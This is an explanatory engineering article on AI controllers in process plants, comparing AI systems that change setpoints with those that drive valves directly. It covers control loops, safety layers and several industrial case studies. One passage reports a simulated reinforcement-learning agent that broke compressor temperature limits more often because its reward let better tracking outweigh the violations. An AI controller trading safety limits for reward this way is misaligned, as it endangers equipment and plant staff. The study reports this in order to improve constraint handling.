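# AI controllers in process plants: changing setpoints versus direct actuation

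## How a process plant is controlled and where an AI system can act

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps refineries, chemical works, cooling plants and similar plants at chosen operating conditions. Temperatures, pressures, levels and flows drift whenever the weather, the feed or the equipment changes, and automatic controllers counteract the drift by moving valves and changing motor speeds. Each controller has a setpoint, the target value for one measured variable, such as 336 K for the temperature of a reactor. To reach the target, the controller changes its manipulated variable, which is a valve opening or motor speed. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, similarly defines control as actively using a plant's inputs to counteract disturbances so that its outputs stay near their setpoints.

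An AI system can control the plant in two main ways. With supervisory setpoint authority, it can change setpoints within limits while conventional controllers move the valves. With direct actuation, it commands the valves or drives itself, with no conventional controller in between. Under setpoint authority, a simple controller keeps correcting the plant between the AI system's decisions and after they stop, whereas direct actuation provides no such correction unless the designers add a backup.

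### One loop, from sensor to valve

The first large continuous plants, around 1920, had one operator for each valve. As Skogestad recounts, on–off controllers came first and made the plant oscillate. Controllers that acted in proportion to the error were smoother but settled slightly off target, and someone had to correct the difference by hand. "Automatic reset", now known as integral action, made this correction automatically. Foxboro sold the first standard controller with both actions in about 1934. Most loops in chemical plants still use this proportional-integral (PI) control, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025). Adding a derivative term, which responds to the rate of change, makes a PID controller, and engineers often say "PID" for the whole family.

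In the simulated plant in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), for example, a reactor and a distillation column turn isopropanol into acetone, with eight PI loops controlling the process. The reaction absorbs heat, so a jacket warms the reactor to hold it at about 336 K. A sensor measures the temperature, and once a minute the controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes a new heating demand. The heating valve moves, the temperature responds, and the next measurement goes back to the controller.

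The controller's law has three lines:

$$e_k = SP_k - PV_k \quad (\text{or } 0 \text{ if the difference is within } \delta)$$

$$u_k = \text{clip}\,(b + K_p e_k + I_k)$$

$$I_{k+1} - I_k = \frac{\Delta t}{T_i}\, K_p\, e_k\, \alpha_k$$

Here $k$ counts the control intervals and $\Delta t$ is the length of each, one minute. $SP$ is the setpoint, $PV$ the measured process variable and $e$ the error between them. The deadband $\delta$, 0.30 K in this loop, keeps the valve from responding to measurement noise. The output $u$ is the heating demand, and "clip" keeps it between the valve's lower and upper limits. The bias $b$ is the output that suits normal conditions. The gain $K_p$ sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present error. $I$ is the accumulated integral term, and the integral time $T_i$ sets how fast it builds up.

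In this loop, $K_p$ is 0.030 per kelvin, $T_i$ is 0.12 hours (7.2 minutes), and normal heating is 0.61 on a scale where 1 is full. Suppose the reactor is at 334 K and the setpoint is 336 K. The proportional term adds 0.030 × 2 = 0.06, so the demand rises from 0.61 to 0.67 at once. If the error stays at 2 K, the integral term adds about 0.008 per minute and equals the proportional term after 7.2 minutes, which is what "integral time" means. The integral stops changing only when the error is inside the deadband, so such a loop does not settle far off target.

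The remaining symbol, $\alpha$, is a switch with the value 1 or 0. It goes to 0 when the valve is at a limit and further integration would push the demand further past that limit. Without this switch, the integral would keep growing while the valve was fully open, and the controller would take a long time to bring the valve back from its limit. When an operator returns a loop from manual to automatic, the controller sets $I = u_{\text{manual}} - b - K_p e$, so that its first automatic output equals the last manual one and the valve does not jump. A PI loop needs an equivalent step when it takes over a valve from an AI controller.

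A simple loop like this does a great deal on its own. When Vyas and Mercangöz warmed the cooling water by 3 K for 40 minutes, the column-pressure loop moved its valve from about 60% to 69% open, and the pressure never deviated by more than 0.011 bar. The controller responded only to the rise in pressure, without a model of the cooling water or a diagnosis of the disturbance.

### Cascade control

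A setpoint can come from another controller as well as from a person. In cascade control, the output of a slow outer controller is the setpoint of a fast inner one. Brandner and Lucia describe the standard reactor case, in which the outer loop compares the reactor temperature with its target and sets a target for the jacket temperature, and the inner loop adjusts the jacket to match. A cascade can also have more than two levels. On a distillation column, a composition controller may set the target of a temperature controller, which sets the target of a flow controller, which moves a valve.

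The inner loop corrects local disturbances, such as a drop in supply pressure, before they affect the variable the outer loop controls. It also compensates for the valve's nonlinearity. Flow through a valve is seldom proportional to its opening, but with an inner loop the flow responds to its setpoint by a factor $L/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the gain around that loop. When $L$ is large, this factor is close to 1 whatever the valve's characteristic, so the outer controller can roughly set the flow itself while the inner loop adjusts the opening. Skogestad remarks that textbooks usually leave out this second benefit.

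The price is speed. The outer loop has to be slower than the inner one, and Skogestad puts the ratio of their time constants at a minimum of 4 and preferably 10. (The time constant is the time a loop needs to cover about 63% of the way to a new target.) After four time constants a simple inner loop has covered 98.2% of the distance, so for practical purposes it has arrived before the outer loop acts again. The same number comes out of a stability argument. If both loops behave as first-order systems with time constants $\tau_1$ (outer) and $\tau_2$ (inner), the motion of the pair depends on the roots of

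$$\tau_1 \tau_2 s^2 + \tau_1 s + 1 = 0,$$

and these are real, meaning that the loops do not set each other oscillating, only if $\tau_1/\tau_2 \geq 4$. A ratio of 10 leaves room for the plant to change, but it uses up time quickly. With four loops in cascade and a flow loop of 10 seconds at the bottom, the outermost has a time constant of 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours.

An AI system that writes setpoints acts as another outer loop, so the same timing limit applies to it. If it changes a setpoint faster than the loop below can follow, the two loops interact and control gets worse, even if each change is sensible on its own. An AI system that drives the valve directly does not have this limit, but it must handle the valve's nonlinearity and supply disturbances itself because it bypasses the loop that would otherwise compensate for them.

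### The layers of control and protection

Plants arrange these controls in layers, each slower than the one below it. The bottom layer, regulatory control, consists of the loops just described, which hold flows, levels, pressures and temperatures and act within seconds to minutes.

Supervisory control comes next, on a scale of minutes. Its most developed form uses model predictive control (MPC), which *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes as repeatedly solving an optimisation problem. A model of the plant starts from the latest measurements and predicts a fixed number of steps ahead. A solver looks for the sequence of inputs that keeps the prediction closest to the targets without breaking any stated limit. The controller applies only the first input, then measures and solves again.

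The next layer up is real-time optimisation, which recalculates the most profitable operating point every few hours or days. It typically uses a steady-state model of the plant to minimise the cost of feed and energy less the value of the products, and passes the result down as setpoints. Production planning is the layer above that and covers days and weeks.

Skogestad reports that most real plants have no automatic optimisation layer, and that MPC is common in refining and petrochemicals but has spread slowly elsewhere. Other industries use PID controllers joined by simple logic. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) gives an example from a gas well. An operator sets the opening of the feed valve by hand. A pressure controller computes the largest opening that keeps the well pressure above 170 bar, and a selector sends the smaller of the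 two openings to the valve. The operator's command therefore takes effect only if it keeps the pressure above that limit. The same logic would work if the command came from an AI system.

MPC usually sits on top of a PID layer and writes setpoints, but Skogestad notes that a supervisory controller may also move some of the physical inputs, such as valves, and that merging the two layers can make sense for some simple processes. Engineers were choosing between writing setpoints and moving valves directly well before machine learning was involved.

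All of these layers rest on the assumption, stated by Alhazmi (2026) in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, that the plant stays within the conditions its designers planned for. When a pump fails or a heat exchanger clogs, the plant may leave those conditions. The automation can then only raise alarms, which don't correct the fault, and shut the plant down as a last resort. The simulated acetone plant has 22 alarms, and a single fault can set off several at once while the regulatory loops are already working at their limits. The operators must work out the cause and start a spare pump, cut production or change a setpoint before the plant trips.

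The control loops and whatever supervises them make up the basic process control system (BPCS). The safety instrumented system (SIS) is an independent set of sensors, logic and final elements that brings the plant to a safe state when a variable crosses a limit. Each of its protective actions is a safety instrumented function (SIF), and an event that requires one is a demand. How reliable a SIF must be depends partly on how often demands occur. An AI controller can change that frequency, so it can affect what is required of the SIS even though the two never exchange a signal.

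In the model of Vyas and Mercangöz, an operator or AI agent may choose a reactor temperature setpoint between 325 and 340 K. At 348 K, a safety function stops the heating and turns on emergency cooling, regardless of the controller's output. This action stays in force until the temperature has fallen below 345 K and someone requests a reset. The model's eleven safety functions read the true state of the simulated plant, so sensor faults that affect a controller do not affect them. Real safety systems have to approximate this with separate instruments. The limits are suitable for a benchmark but do not come from a formal hazard study.

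The same model sets out the order of authority as a chain of four signals:

$$u^{\text{BPCS}} \rightarrow u^{\text{sup}} \rightarrow u^{\text{SIS}} \rightarrow u^{\text{act}}$$

The regulatory loops generate an initial command. Supervisory commands, including those from an AI agent, can change it where permitted, and any active safety function then overrides the result. The equipment may still not do what it is commanded to do. For example, a vent that a fault holds at 20% will stay there even if a safety function commands it to open fully. The safety system can have final authority whether the AI changes setpoints or controls actuators directly, but that authority doesn't help in either case if a valve is stuck.

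### The Purdue levels

A second way to describe a plant is the Purdue model, which sorts its computers and other systems into levels, from the equipment up to the business offices. Theodore Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed the model in the 1990s. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, use it in their joint guidance on AI in industrial plants and give examples of AI at each level.

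| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors, valves, drives | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line: distributed control systems, operator screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
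| 3 | Site-wide supervision: production management, data historians | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Workflow, analysis of exported plant data |

According to the guidance, predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3 and large language models of levels 4 and 5. In recent exceptions to this pattern, Vyas and Mercangöz, and separately Alhazmi, connect language models to the setpoints of running control loops, so far in simulation.

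These levels do not correspond exactly to the layers of control. Regulatory and supervisory control, for instance, often run in the same distributed control system. The level on which a piece of software runs also does not determine what it is allowed to write. The guidance gives anomaly detection as one use for an edge controller, a small industrial computer close to the equipment, and a model that only flags anomalies changes nothing in the plant. But Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese supplier of control systems, announced a service that puts its "autonomous control AI" on edge controllers too. A program on an office network could also open a valve if someone had built a path for the command, though whether anyone should build one is a matter for the rules on network access.

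### Where an AI system can attach

Himmel and colleagues point out that machine learning can support or replace a component at any layer of control. Sorting these uses by which values the software is allowed to write is more useful here than sorting them by layer.

An advisory AI system reads measurements and makes recommendations but writes nothing to the control system, and an operator decides whether to act on its advice. This is the least intrusive way to connect AI to a plant, but CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely on such a system can overlook problems it fails to detect and can lose the skill of running the plant without it.

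An AI system that is allowed to write setpoints takes over part of the work of an operator or an optimiser. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes one design in which a learned scheduler picks economic targets and an MPC layer below it enforces the constraints. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. Designers can build limits on the AI system's actions into the command format. In Alhazmi's system, the language model may adjust setpoints within validated limits, switch on protective components that engineers have prepared, run audited procedures, do nothing, or begin an orderly shutdown. The format cannot express a valve opening, so the model cannot send one even if it errs or is badly prompted.

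An AI system can also act, less obviously, by tuning controllers. Brandner and Lucia train an agent in simulation to choose the gains of PID controllers together with the parameters of a batch recipe, the sequence of steps and conditions by which a reactor fills, heats and empties. A new gain changes how the controller moves the valve in response to every later error. It leaves the setpoint alone and does not by itself disturb a steady plant, but too high a gain can make a quiet loop oscillate. Retuning therefore reaches further into the regulatory layer than a setpoint change does, even though the PID controller still determines the final command to the valve. Vyas and Mercangöz do not let their agents retune controllers at all.

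Some failures, such as a pump breaking down, call for a start or stop command because changing a setpoint cannot correct them. The agents in *OperAItor* can start the standby pump in any of five pairs. They can also request auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling or hydrogen blowdown, the rapid venting of gas from the reactor. The distinction between supervising and actuating is less clear here, because an agent with no access to the control valves can still cause a blowdown valve to open. The consequences of each such command matter more than whether it counts as supervision or actuation.

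Finally, an AI system can issue the valve and drive commands itself. A learned controller can replace a PID loop, or take over a valve that operators used to set by hand because no loop could control it adequately. Bloor and colleagues describe an intermediate form that embeds the PID structure inside the learned controller, which keeps some of the familiar behaviour while learning adjusts the rest.

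### What companies mean by "direct control"

Public accounts of industrial deployments often omit which of these permissions the AI system has. The phrase "direct control" sometimes means direct actuation, but not always. In March 2023 ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, and Yokogawa announced the formal adoption of a reinforcement learning algorithm for "direct control of a plant", after almost a year of trials on a distillation column. Existing controllers had been unable to control the column, and experienced staff had been setting valves by hand.

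A Korean-language case study by Yokogawa adds that the partners wanted the AI to control the manipulated variables. That could mean setpoints or valves, since in a cascade the outer controller's manipulated variable is the inner controller's setpoint. But the case study also names two valves in the column's heating system, and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the algorithm as operating those two valves and remaining in everyday use, so "direct" control here does mean control of the valves.

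Yokogawa (2025) reported that, in a later project, several AI agents "directly and autonomously control" the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The announcement describes simulator training, a three-phase rollout, integration with the plant's existing control system and a fall in manual intervention by operators. It does not specify whether the agents write setpoints or valve commands, and the details it gives are consistent with either.

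An announcement that an AI system has "direct" control may mean only that no person approves each action. The system could be changing setpoints or moving valves, since either can be done with or without approval. The announcement needs to specify whether the regulatory loop stays in automatic and receives a new setpoint, or the AI system sets the valve opening in place of the loop.

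## AI systems that change setpoints

An AI system's request for a new setpoint passes through several checks and limits before the valve moves. Control engineers designed most of these for human operators and outer control loops, but they also apply to an AI system that writes to the same place.

### From the new setpoint to the valve

The first check is whether the setpoint is within its permitted range. In the simulated acetone plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, the command interface rejects a reactor temperature setpoint outside 325 to 340 K and returns it to the AI agent for correction. An industrial controller may instead clamp the value to the limit. The block described in Rockwell Automation's *Enhanced PID (PIDE)* does this and raises a status flag. If an AI system requested 3,400 K because of a misplaced decimal point, rejection would leave the reactor at its old setpoint, while clamping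 would heat it to 340 K.

A rate limit then spreads a large change over time. The newer block in Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* can ramp the setpoint, with separate limits for increases and decreases. Designers can get a similar effect by letting the AI system request only small changes.

The loop must also be in automatic. In manual, an operator or another program sets the valve, so a new setpoint has no immediate effect. Its later effect depends on the configuration. The limiter in ManualsLib's *SV variation rate & high/low limiter* restricts the setpoint's rate of change in automatic and cascade modes but not in manual. The PID block in ManualsOnline's *Fisher 8800C Automobile Parts User Manual* (an industrial instrument manual, despite its title) has an option that makes the setpoint follow the measurement while the loop is in manual. This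 overwrites the AI system's setpoint, and the loop returns to automatic with no error to correct.

Without this tracking, a forgotten setpoint can take effect when someone switches the loop back to automatic. Bumpless transfer keeps the valve from jumping at the switch but not from drifting afterward. With an error of 4 K, the integral term of the reactor loop would add about 0.017 to the heating command every minute. One validation scheme that Vyas and Mercangöz test therefore requires procedural checks that the loop is in automatic and its measurement is verified before a setpoint change goes through.

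The PI law then computes the valve command, clips it to the valve's limits and stops integrating if the valve has reached one of them. The outer loop of a cascade also needs this protection against integral windup. Rockwell Automation's PPID block accepts a signal that the inner loop has reached a limit, and then stops integrating in that direction.

An AI system that writes setpoints needs the same information, especially if it changes them in increments, because the setpoint then accumulates those changes as an integral term accumulates error. If the valve is fully open, the reactor is still too cold, and the agent keeps raising the setpoint in response, the setpoint will reach the top of its permitted range. The loop will then drive the temperature toward that setpoint as soon as heating capacity returns. The Fisher block sends the setpoint back to the supervising computer after all ramping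 and limiting, so the computer can compare the setpoint it requested with the one the loop is using.

### A step to 340 K in the reactor loop

The reactor normally runs at 335.74 K with a heating command of 0.61. Suppose an agent asks for 340 K, the highest permitted setpoint. The error is 4.26 K, and with the gain of 0.030 per kelvin the first new command is

$$u = 0.61 + 0.030 \times 4.26 \approx 0.74.$$

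The largest increase the agent can request from normal conditions therefore uses about a third of the spare heating capacity at first. The integral term then adds at most 0.018 per minute, while the proportional term falls by 0.03 for every kelvin the reactor warms. Once the reactor reaches 340 K, the proportional term is zero and the integral term supplies the extra heat required at the higher temperature.

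In the published step test, this loop overshot by 6% of the step and settled in 10.5 minutes. The test uses a fairly loose definition of settled: within 20% of the step or two deadbands. If the 6% overshoot applied here, the temperature would peak near 340.3 K, well below the trip at 348 K.

Lowering the setpoint from 335.74 to 325 K is a larger step than raising it to 340 K, but it also keeps the valve within its limits. The heating command first drops to about 0.29, so some heating stays on. A ramp would make either change even more gradual. At 0.5 K per minute, for instance, the rise to 340 K would take eight and a half minutes, and the heating command would initially change by only 0.015.

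This moderation comes from the loop's tuning. With three times the gain, the same request for 340 K would take the heating command to 0.99 at once. Anyone who approves a setpoint range for an AI system therefore also relies on the loop's gains, and should review the range if those gains change. Vyas and Mercangöz caution that their setpoint limits do not guarantee a safe path for the process, and a series of individually permitted setpoints can still do harm.

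### Between the AI system's decisions

The loop also handles disturbances without waiting for the AI system. When Vyas and Mercangöz disturbed the feed temperature and the steam pressure for 40 minutes, the controlled temperatures moved by at most 0.16 and 0.35 K respectively, then returned to their setpoints. If an AI system decided every five minutes, as the cooling systems described below do, such a loop could make five corrections between decisions. The AI system can therefore take time to search for a good setpoint.

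If the AI system stops, the loop can keep holding a setpoint that has already passed the range check, though that setpoint may become a poor target as feed or production changes. According to ManualsOnline, the Fisher block falls back to automatic when a computer stops sending setpoints, but under direct actuation, when a computer stops sending valve outputs, it falls back to manual.

### When the loop cannot deliver

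Changing a setpoint works only if the loop's valve has room to move and its measurement is roughly right. The column-pressure loop in the acetone plant normally holds its cooling-water valve about 60% open. One of the simulated faults cuts the condenser's effectiveness to 0.2. Even fully open, the valve then provides only about a third of the normal cooling at the same temperature difference (1.0 × 0.2, against 0.6 × 1.0). The loop's output saturates, so lowering the pressure setpoint has no effect, and the AI system has to do something else, such as reduce the feed.

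A stuck valve similarly stops the loop from working, as it would with direct actuation. If the reactor heater jams at full output, it keeps heating even if the AI system lowers the setpoint and the controller reduces its command to zero.

A biased sensor can make the loop push the plant towards a trip. In another of the simulated faults, the reactor pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. At the normal pressure of 3.0 bar the controller receives a reading of 1.8 bar, so it closes the hydrogen vent to raise the pressure. The reading would return to 3.0 bar only at a true pressure of 4.2 bar, but a safety function acts at 4.0 bar. If an AI system detected the bias, it could compensate by choosing the lowest permitted setpoint, 2.5 bar, which corresponds to a true pressure of 3.7 bar. Rockwell Automation's PPID block can mark a measurement as bad or uncertain, but that does not catch a sensor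 that drifts while its signal still appears valid.

When an operator puts a loop in manual, the controller stops making automatic corrections, and the AI system's setpoint changes no longer affect the process. An AI system that does not read the loop's mode may keep changing the setpoint anyway.

### Google's data-centre cooling

The best-known AI system for controlling a cooling plant began by making recommendations. In 2016 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, described neural networks trained on records from thousands of data-centre sensors. One group predicted power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling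 by 40%.

Operators found that carrying out these recommendations themselves took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the autonomous system that followed. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read the sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that satisfied its safety constraints with the lowest predicted energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions. The data centre's control system checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could switch from AI control back to the existing rules at any time.

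The improvement in energy used per ton of cooling rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. Google had limited the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Comparing the 30% with the 40% from 2016 does not show how much saving was given up, because the 30% is an average across several data centres over a year and the 40% comes from a live test of the earlier system. The 30% is also a comparison with past performance, so changes in weather, load or equipment may have contributed.

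Gamble and Gao call this "direct control" because no operator carries out the actions, but they do not list the variables the software wrote to. DeepMind's training data included both setpoints and pump speeds, so it is unclear whether the system commanded any drive itself. The description of a successor system for commercial buildings comes closest to answering this.

### Twelve variables in a commercial cooling plant

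Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the data-centre approach to two sites with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. Each site had a chiller plant, which makes cold water for air conditioning. Chillers cool the water, cooling towers release the heat outdoors, and pumps circulate the water. In cold weather the plant can also cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, which engineers call free cooling. At one of the sites, the system wrote these variables:

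| Variable | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Water temperature setpoint for each of three chillers | 40 to 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C) |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52 °F |
| Cooling-tower temperature | 40 to 100 °F |
| Condenser-water pump flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute |
| Chilled-water differential pressure | 12.5 to 20 psi |
| Number of chillers in mechanical cooling | 0 to 3 |
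| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Number of cooling towers | 1 to 3 |
| Number of condenser-water pumps | 1 to 3 |
| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1 to 3 |

Seven of the twelve variables are setpoints and five are equipment counts, with no valve openings or motor speeds among them. The control is therefore supervisory, but it extends beyond setpoints because changing a count starts or stops a large machine. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules instead of the learned model to choose the number of chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once in two hours, which is much longer than the model's 15-minute prediction horizon.

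Luo and colleagues describe the data-centre problem as very similar to theirs and say that their system added the numbers of chillers and pumps to what it controlled. Google's data-centre system therefore probably wrote mostly setpoints too, although no published list of its outputs confirms this.

Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied 59 constraints on the actions themselves. Ten neural networks predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on 24 constrained measurements. For a measurement with an upper limit $u$, the software kept a candidate only if

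$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \leq u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average prediction of the ten networks, $\sigma_c$ is the spread between them, and $\alpha$ was set to 1. When the networks disagreed, a candidate had to stay further from the limit. From the remaining candidates the software usually chose the one with the smallest $\mu_E + \alpha\,\sigma_E$, the same sum for energy. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising action about which it was less certain, to collect more informative data. The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could modify the action before passing it to the equipment.

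The software can guarantee that its requests satisfy the 59 action constraints, but not that the plant will satisfy the 24 measurement constraints, because the networks may be wrong and the weather may change. In the experiments, it satisfied the measurement constraints about as often as Trane's rule-based controller did. Writing the constraints down also proved difficult, because facility managers could recognise a bad situation but had never needed to list every limit in advance. When a combination of constraints left no permitted action, the rule-based controller took over. The engineers also relaxed some limits after noticing that the existing controller was taking actions forbidden to the AI system.

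Over three months, the AI system and the rule-based controller ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The AI system used 9% less energy at a university campus and 13% less at a mixed-use building. This comparison is stronger evidence than Google's, which used past performance as the baseline. Trane had also already tuned its rule-based controller for the project, which made it harder to beat. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran near its maximum and the AI system had fewer options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reasonably counts the result as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

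In one case, the AI system learned to correct for a bad sensor by changing a setpoint. The water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in that pipe, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced water that measured 43 °F in the pipe, colder than necessary. The AI system learned to request 47 °F, which gave 45 °F in the pipe and saved energy. The chiller's own control loop could not have made this correction, because its reading already matched its setpoint. However, the correction depends on the pipe sensor being accurate. If that sensor had been the faulty one, the same request would have delivered water 2 °F too warm while every reading stayed within its limit.

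Several times during the experiment, engineers also revised the software that turned the AI system's requests into equipment commands. A system that learns from the effects of its setpoints learns how the control loops and logic between it and the equipment behave, as well as how the plant behaves, so each revision makes some of its training data out of date.

### Offshore gas compression

*Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) adds reinforcement learning to a simulated offshore platform that separates carbon dioxide from natural gas, exports the treated gas and reinjects the rest. A poor setpoint can overheat a compressor. The compressors share pipework, so a change in one part affects pressures elsewhere. The existing PI loops hold each pressure locally but do not coordinate the platform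 as a whole.

The agent adjusts five targets: the flow that bypasses the separation unit, the suction and discharge pressures of the export compressors, and the suction pressures of the carbon dioxide and injection compressors. It can change each target only by a limited amount at a time. It does not alter the PI loops or the loops that protect the compressors against surge, a damaging reversal of flow.

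In the test, the flow of gas from production suddenly rose by 20 kg per second. Compared with PI loops with fixed setpoints, the agent cut the total tracking error by about 54%, and by about 56% on a measure that gives more weight to persistent errors. Fixed setpoints are an easy baseline to beat when the plant needs new ones, so the comparison with a nonlinear predictive controller that could adjust the same five targets is more informative. The agent's tracking came within 4 to 5% of that controller's, which needed about 55 times as much computing time.

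The agent did worse on safety, with 80 to 90% more violations of the compressors' temperature limits than the predictive controller and a total violation size about 40% greater. It also violated the limits more than the fixed-setpoint loops did. The agent's training reward subtracted points for high temperatures, so better tracking could outweigh a short violation. The system of Luo and colleagues instead discards any action that it predicts will break a limit, and then compares the energy use of the rest. Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that practical use would need hard constraints or a filter on the agent's actions.

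In this study, the conventional loops worked correctly, but temperatures still exceeded their limits. A pressure loop holds pressure at the setpoint it receives, even if that pressure overheats a compressor. Keeping the regulatory layer protects the variables that have their own loops. For other variables, the designers must constrain the setpoints or add a separate override.

### What plants use now

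*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage in which a computer model of the plant only monitors it, and a second in which the model suggests setpoint changes that the building's standard control loops carry out.

Several of the AI systems that companies announced in 2026 advise staff but do not write to the control system. Evonik, a German chemicals group, reported in November that its Oxeno business uses AI models at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers trained the models on more than a million simulated operating conditions. Operators see the recommendations on a dashboard and make the final decision. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the data centre operator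 Aligned is deploying AI agents across its sites as a read-only layer that looks for early signs of trouble and advises staff.

Other products go further, but their announcements leave the extent of their authority unclear. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) describes a Honeywell product whose agents can coordinate actions across a site's existing systems without an operator. A pilot is under way at an NVIDIA campus. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at Borouge's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The platform makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf when something goes wrong, but the announcement does not specify whether that includes changing setpoints, starting pumps or moving valves.

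## AI systems that move valves and drives directly

An AI system that sends valve openings or motor speeds does the work of both the regulatory loop and the operator. In the acetone plant's reactor, a request for the highest permitted setpoint raises the heating command from 0.61 to about 0.74 at first. An AI system with direct control of the same valve could send 1.0, full heating, in one step. A range check would not stop it, because the valve may need any opening between 0 and 1. Designers can set narrower limits or cap the change per step, though a cap also slows the AI system when it needs to reduce the heating quickly.

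### Doing the regulatory loop's work

A trained policy, the rule that turns measurements into actions, does not automatically correct disturbances as thoroughly as a PI loop. Many policies are fixed functions, so the same recent measurements always produce the same valve opening. Suppose such a policy holds a reactor at its target temperature with the heating valve at 0.61. The feed then turns colder, and holding the target now takes 0.66. If the policy has no measurement of the feed temperature, it cannot bring the reactor all the way back, because at the target it would receive the same readings as before and set the valve to 0.61 again. The temperature therefore settles a little below the target, where the policy opens the valve further.

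In a PI loop, integral action removes steady-state error. Designers of a learned controller can address this error by measuring the disturbance that causes it, adding the accumulated error to the policy's inputs, or having the policy output changes in the valve opening instead of the opening itself.

The interval between decisions also limits what the AI system can correct, because the valve stays where it is in the meantime. If a vessel's level may vary by 5% on either side of its target, and a rise in inflow lifts it by 1% per minute, the level reaches the edge of its band in five minutes. A controller that acts once a minute has several chances to respond before then, but with one that acts every 15 minutes, the level may be 15% too high before the valve moves. Yokogawa (2023) offers a learned controller with control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds, but a system that decides every five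 minutes, like that of Luo and colleagues, would be too slow for most flow and pressure control.

Each output also moves equipment. A policy that reacts to measurement noise sends a valve back and forth, which wears it out and disturbs the process. The PI loop in the acetone plant has a deadband against this, and a learned controller needs some equivalent. One common approach is to penalise control effort during training. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, use the reward

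$$r_t = -\left(e_t^{\top} Q\, e_t + u_t^{\top} R\, u_t\right),$$

where $e$ holds the errors, $u$ holds the inputs, and the weights $Q$ and $R$ set how much each counts. The second term penalises large inputs, so a policy that made a valve tremble around a small opening would lose little by it. A penalty on the change from one input to the next would address that more directly. Either penalty only discourages movement during training, while a rate limit in the control system enforces the restriction at run time.

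### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has used an AI system to directly control a distillation column for years. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat from other processes warms the column, and steam supplies the rest of the heat. The waste heat is cheap but its supply varies, and rain or snow can cool the equipment suddenly. Product quality suffers if the liquid level in the column fluctuates. Operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's 2026 account, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

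The plant's engineers had tried to automate the two valves with the distributed control system (DCS) and with advanced process control (APC), the family of methods that includes MPC, but neither worked well enough. According to Yokogawa (2022), PID control generally works poorly when there are several outside disturbances at once or the target changes often, and APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in feed composition or modified equipment. The column also had two competing goals, keeping the level steady and using waste heat, and a single PID loop cannot balance them because it has only one measurement and one target.

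These reasons come from Yokogawa, which sells the AI system. Conventional control logic can rank two heat sources so that steam flows only when the waste heat runs short, and Yokogawa's accounts do not compare the AI system with a conventional scheme redesigned for this column. The case is therefore good evidence that a learned controller can do a job that the plant's existing automation could not, but weak evidence that nothing simpler would have worked. The AI system also did not replace a working loop. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the company had deliberately left effective PID and APC loops alone and looked for a task that still needed frequent manual work.

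### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It grew out of an algorithm for training robots with many degrees of freedom, as a Yokogawa consultant explains in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025).

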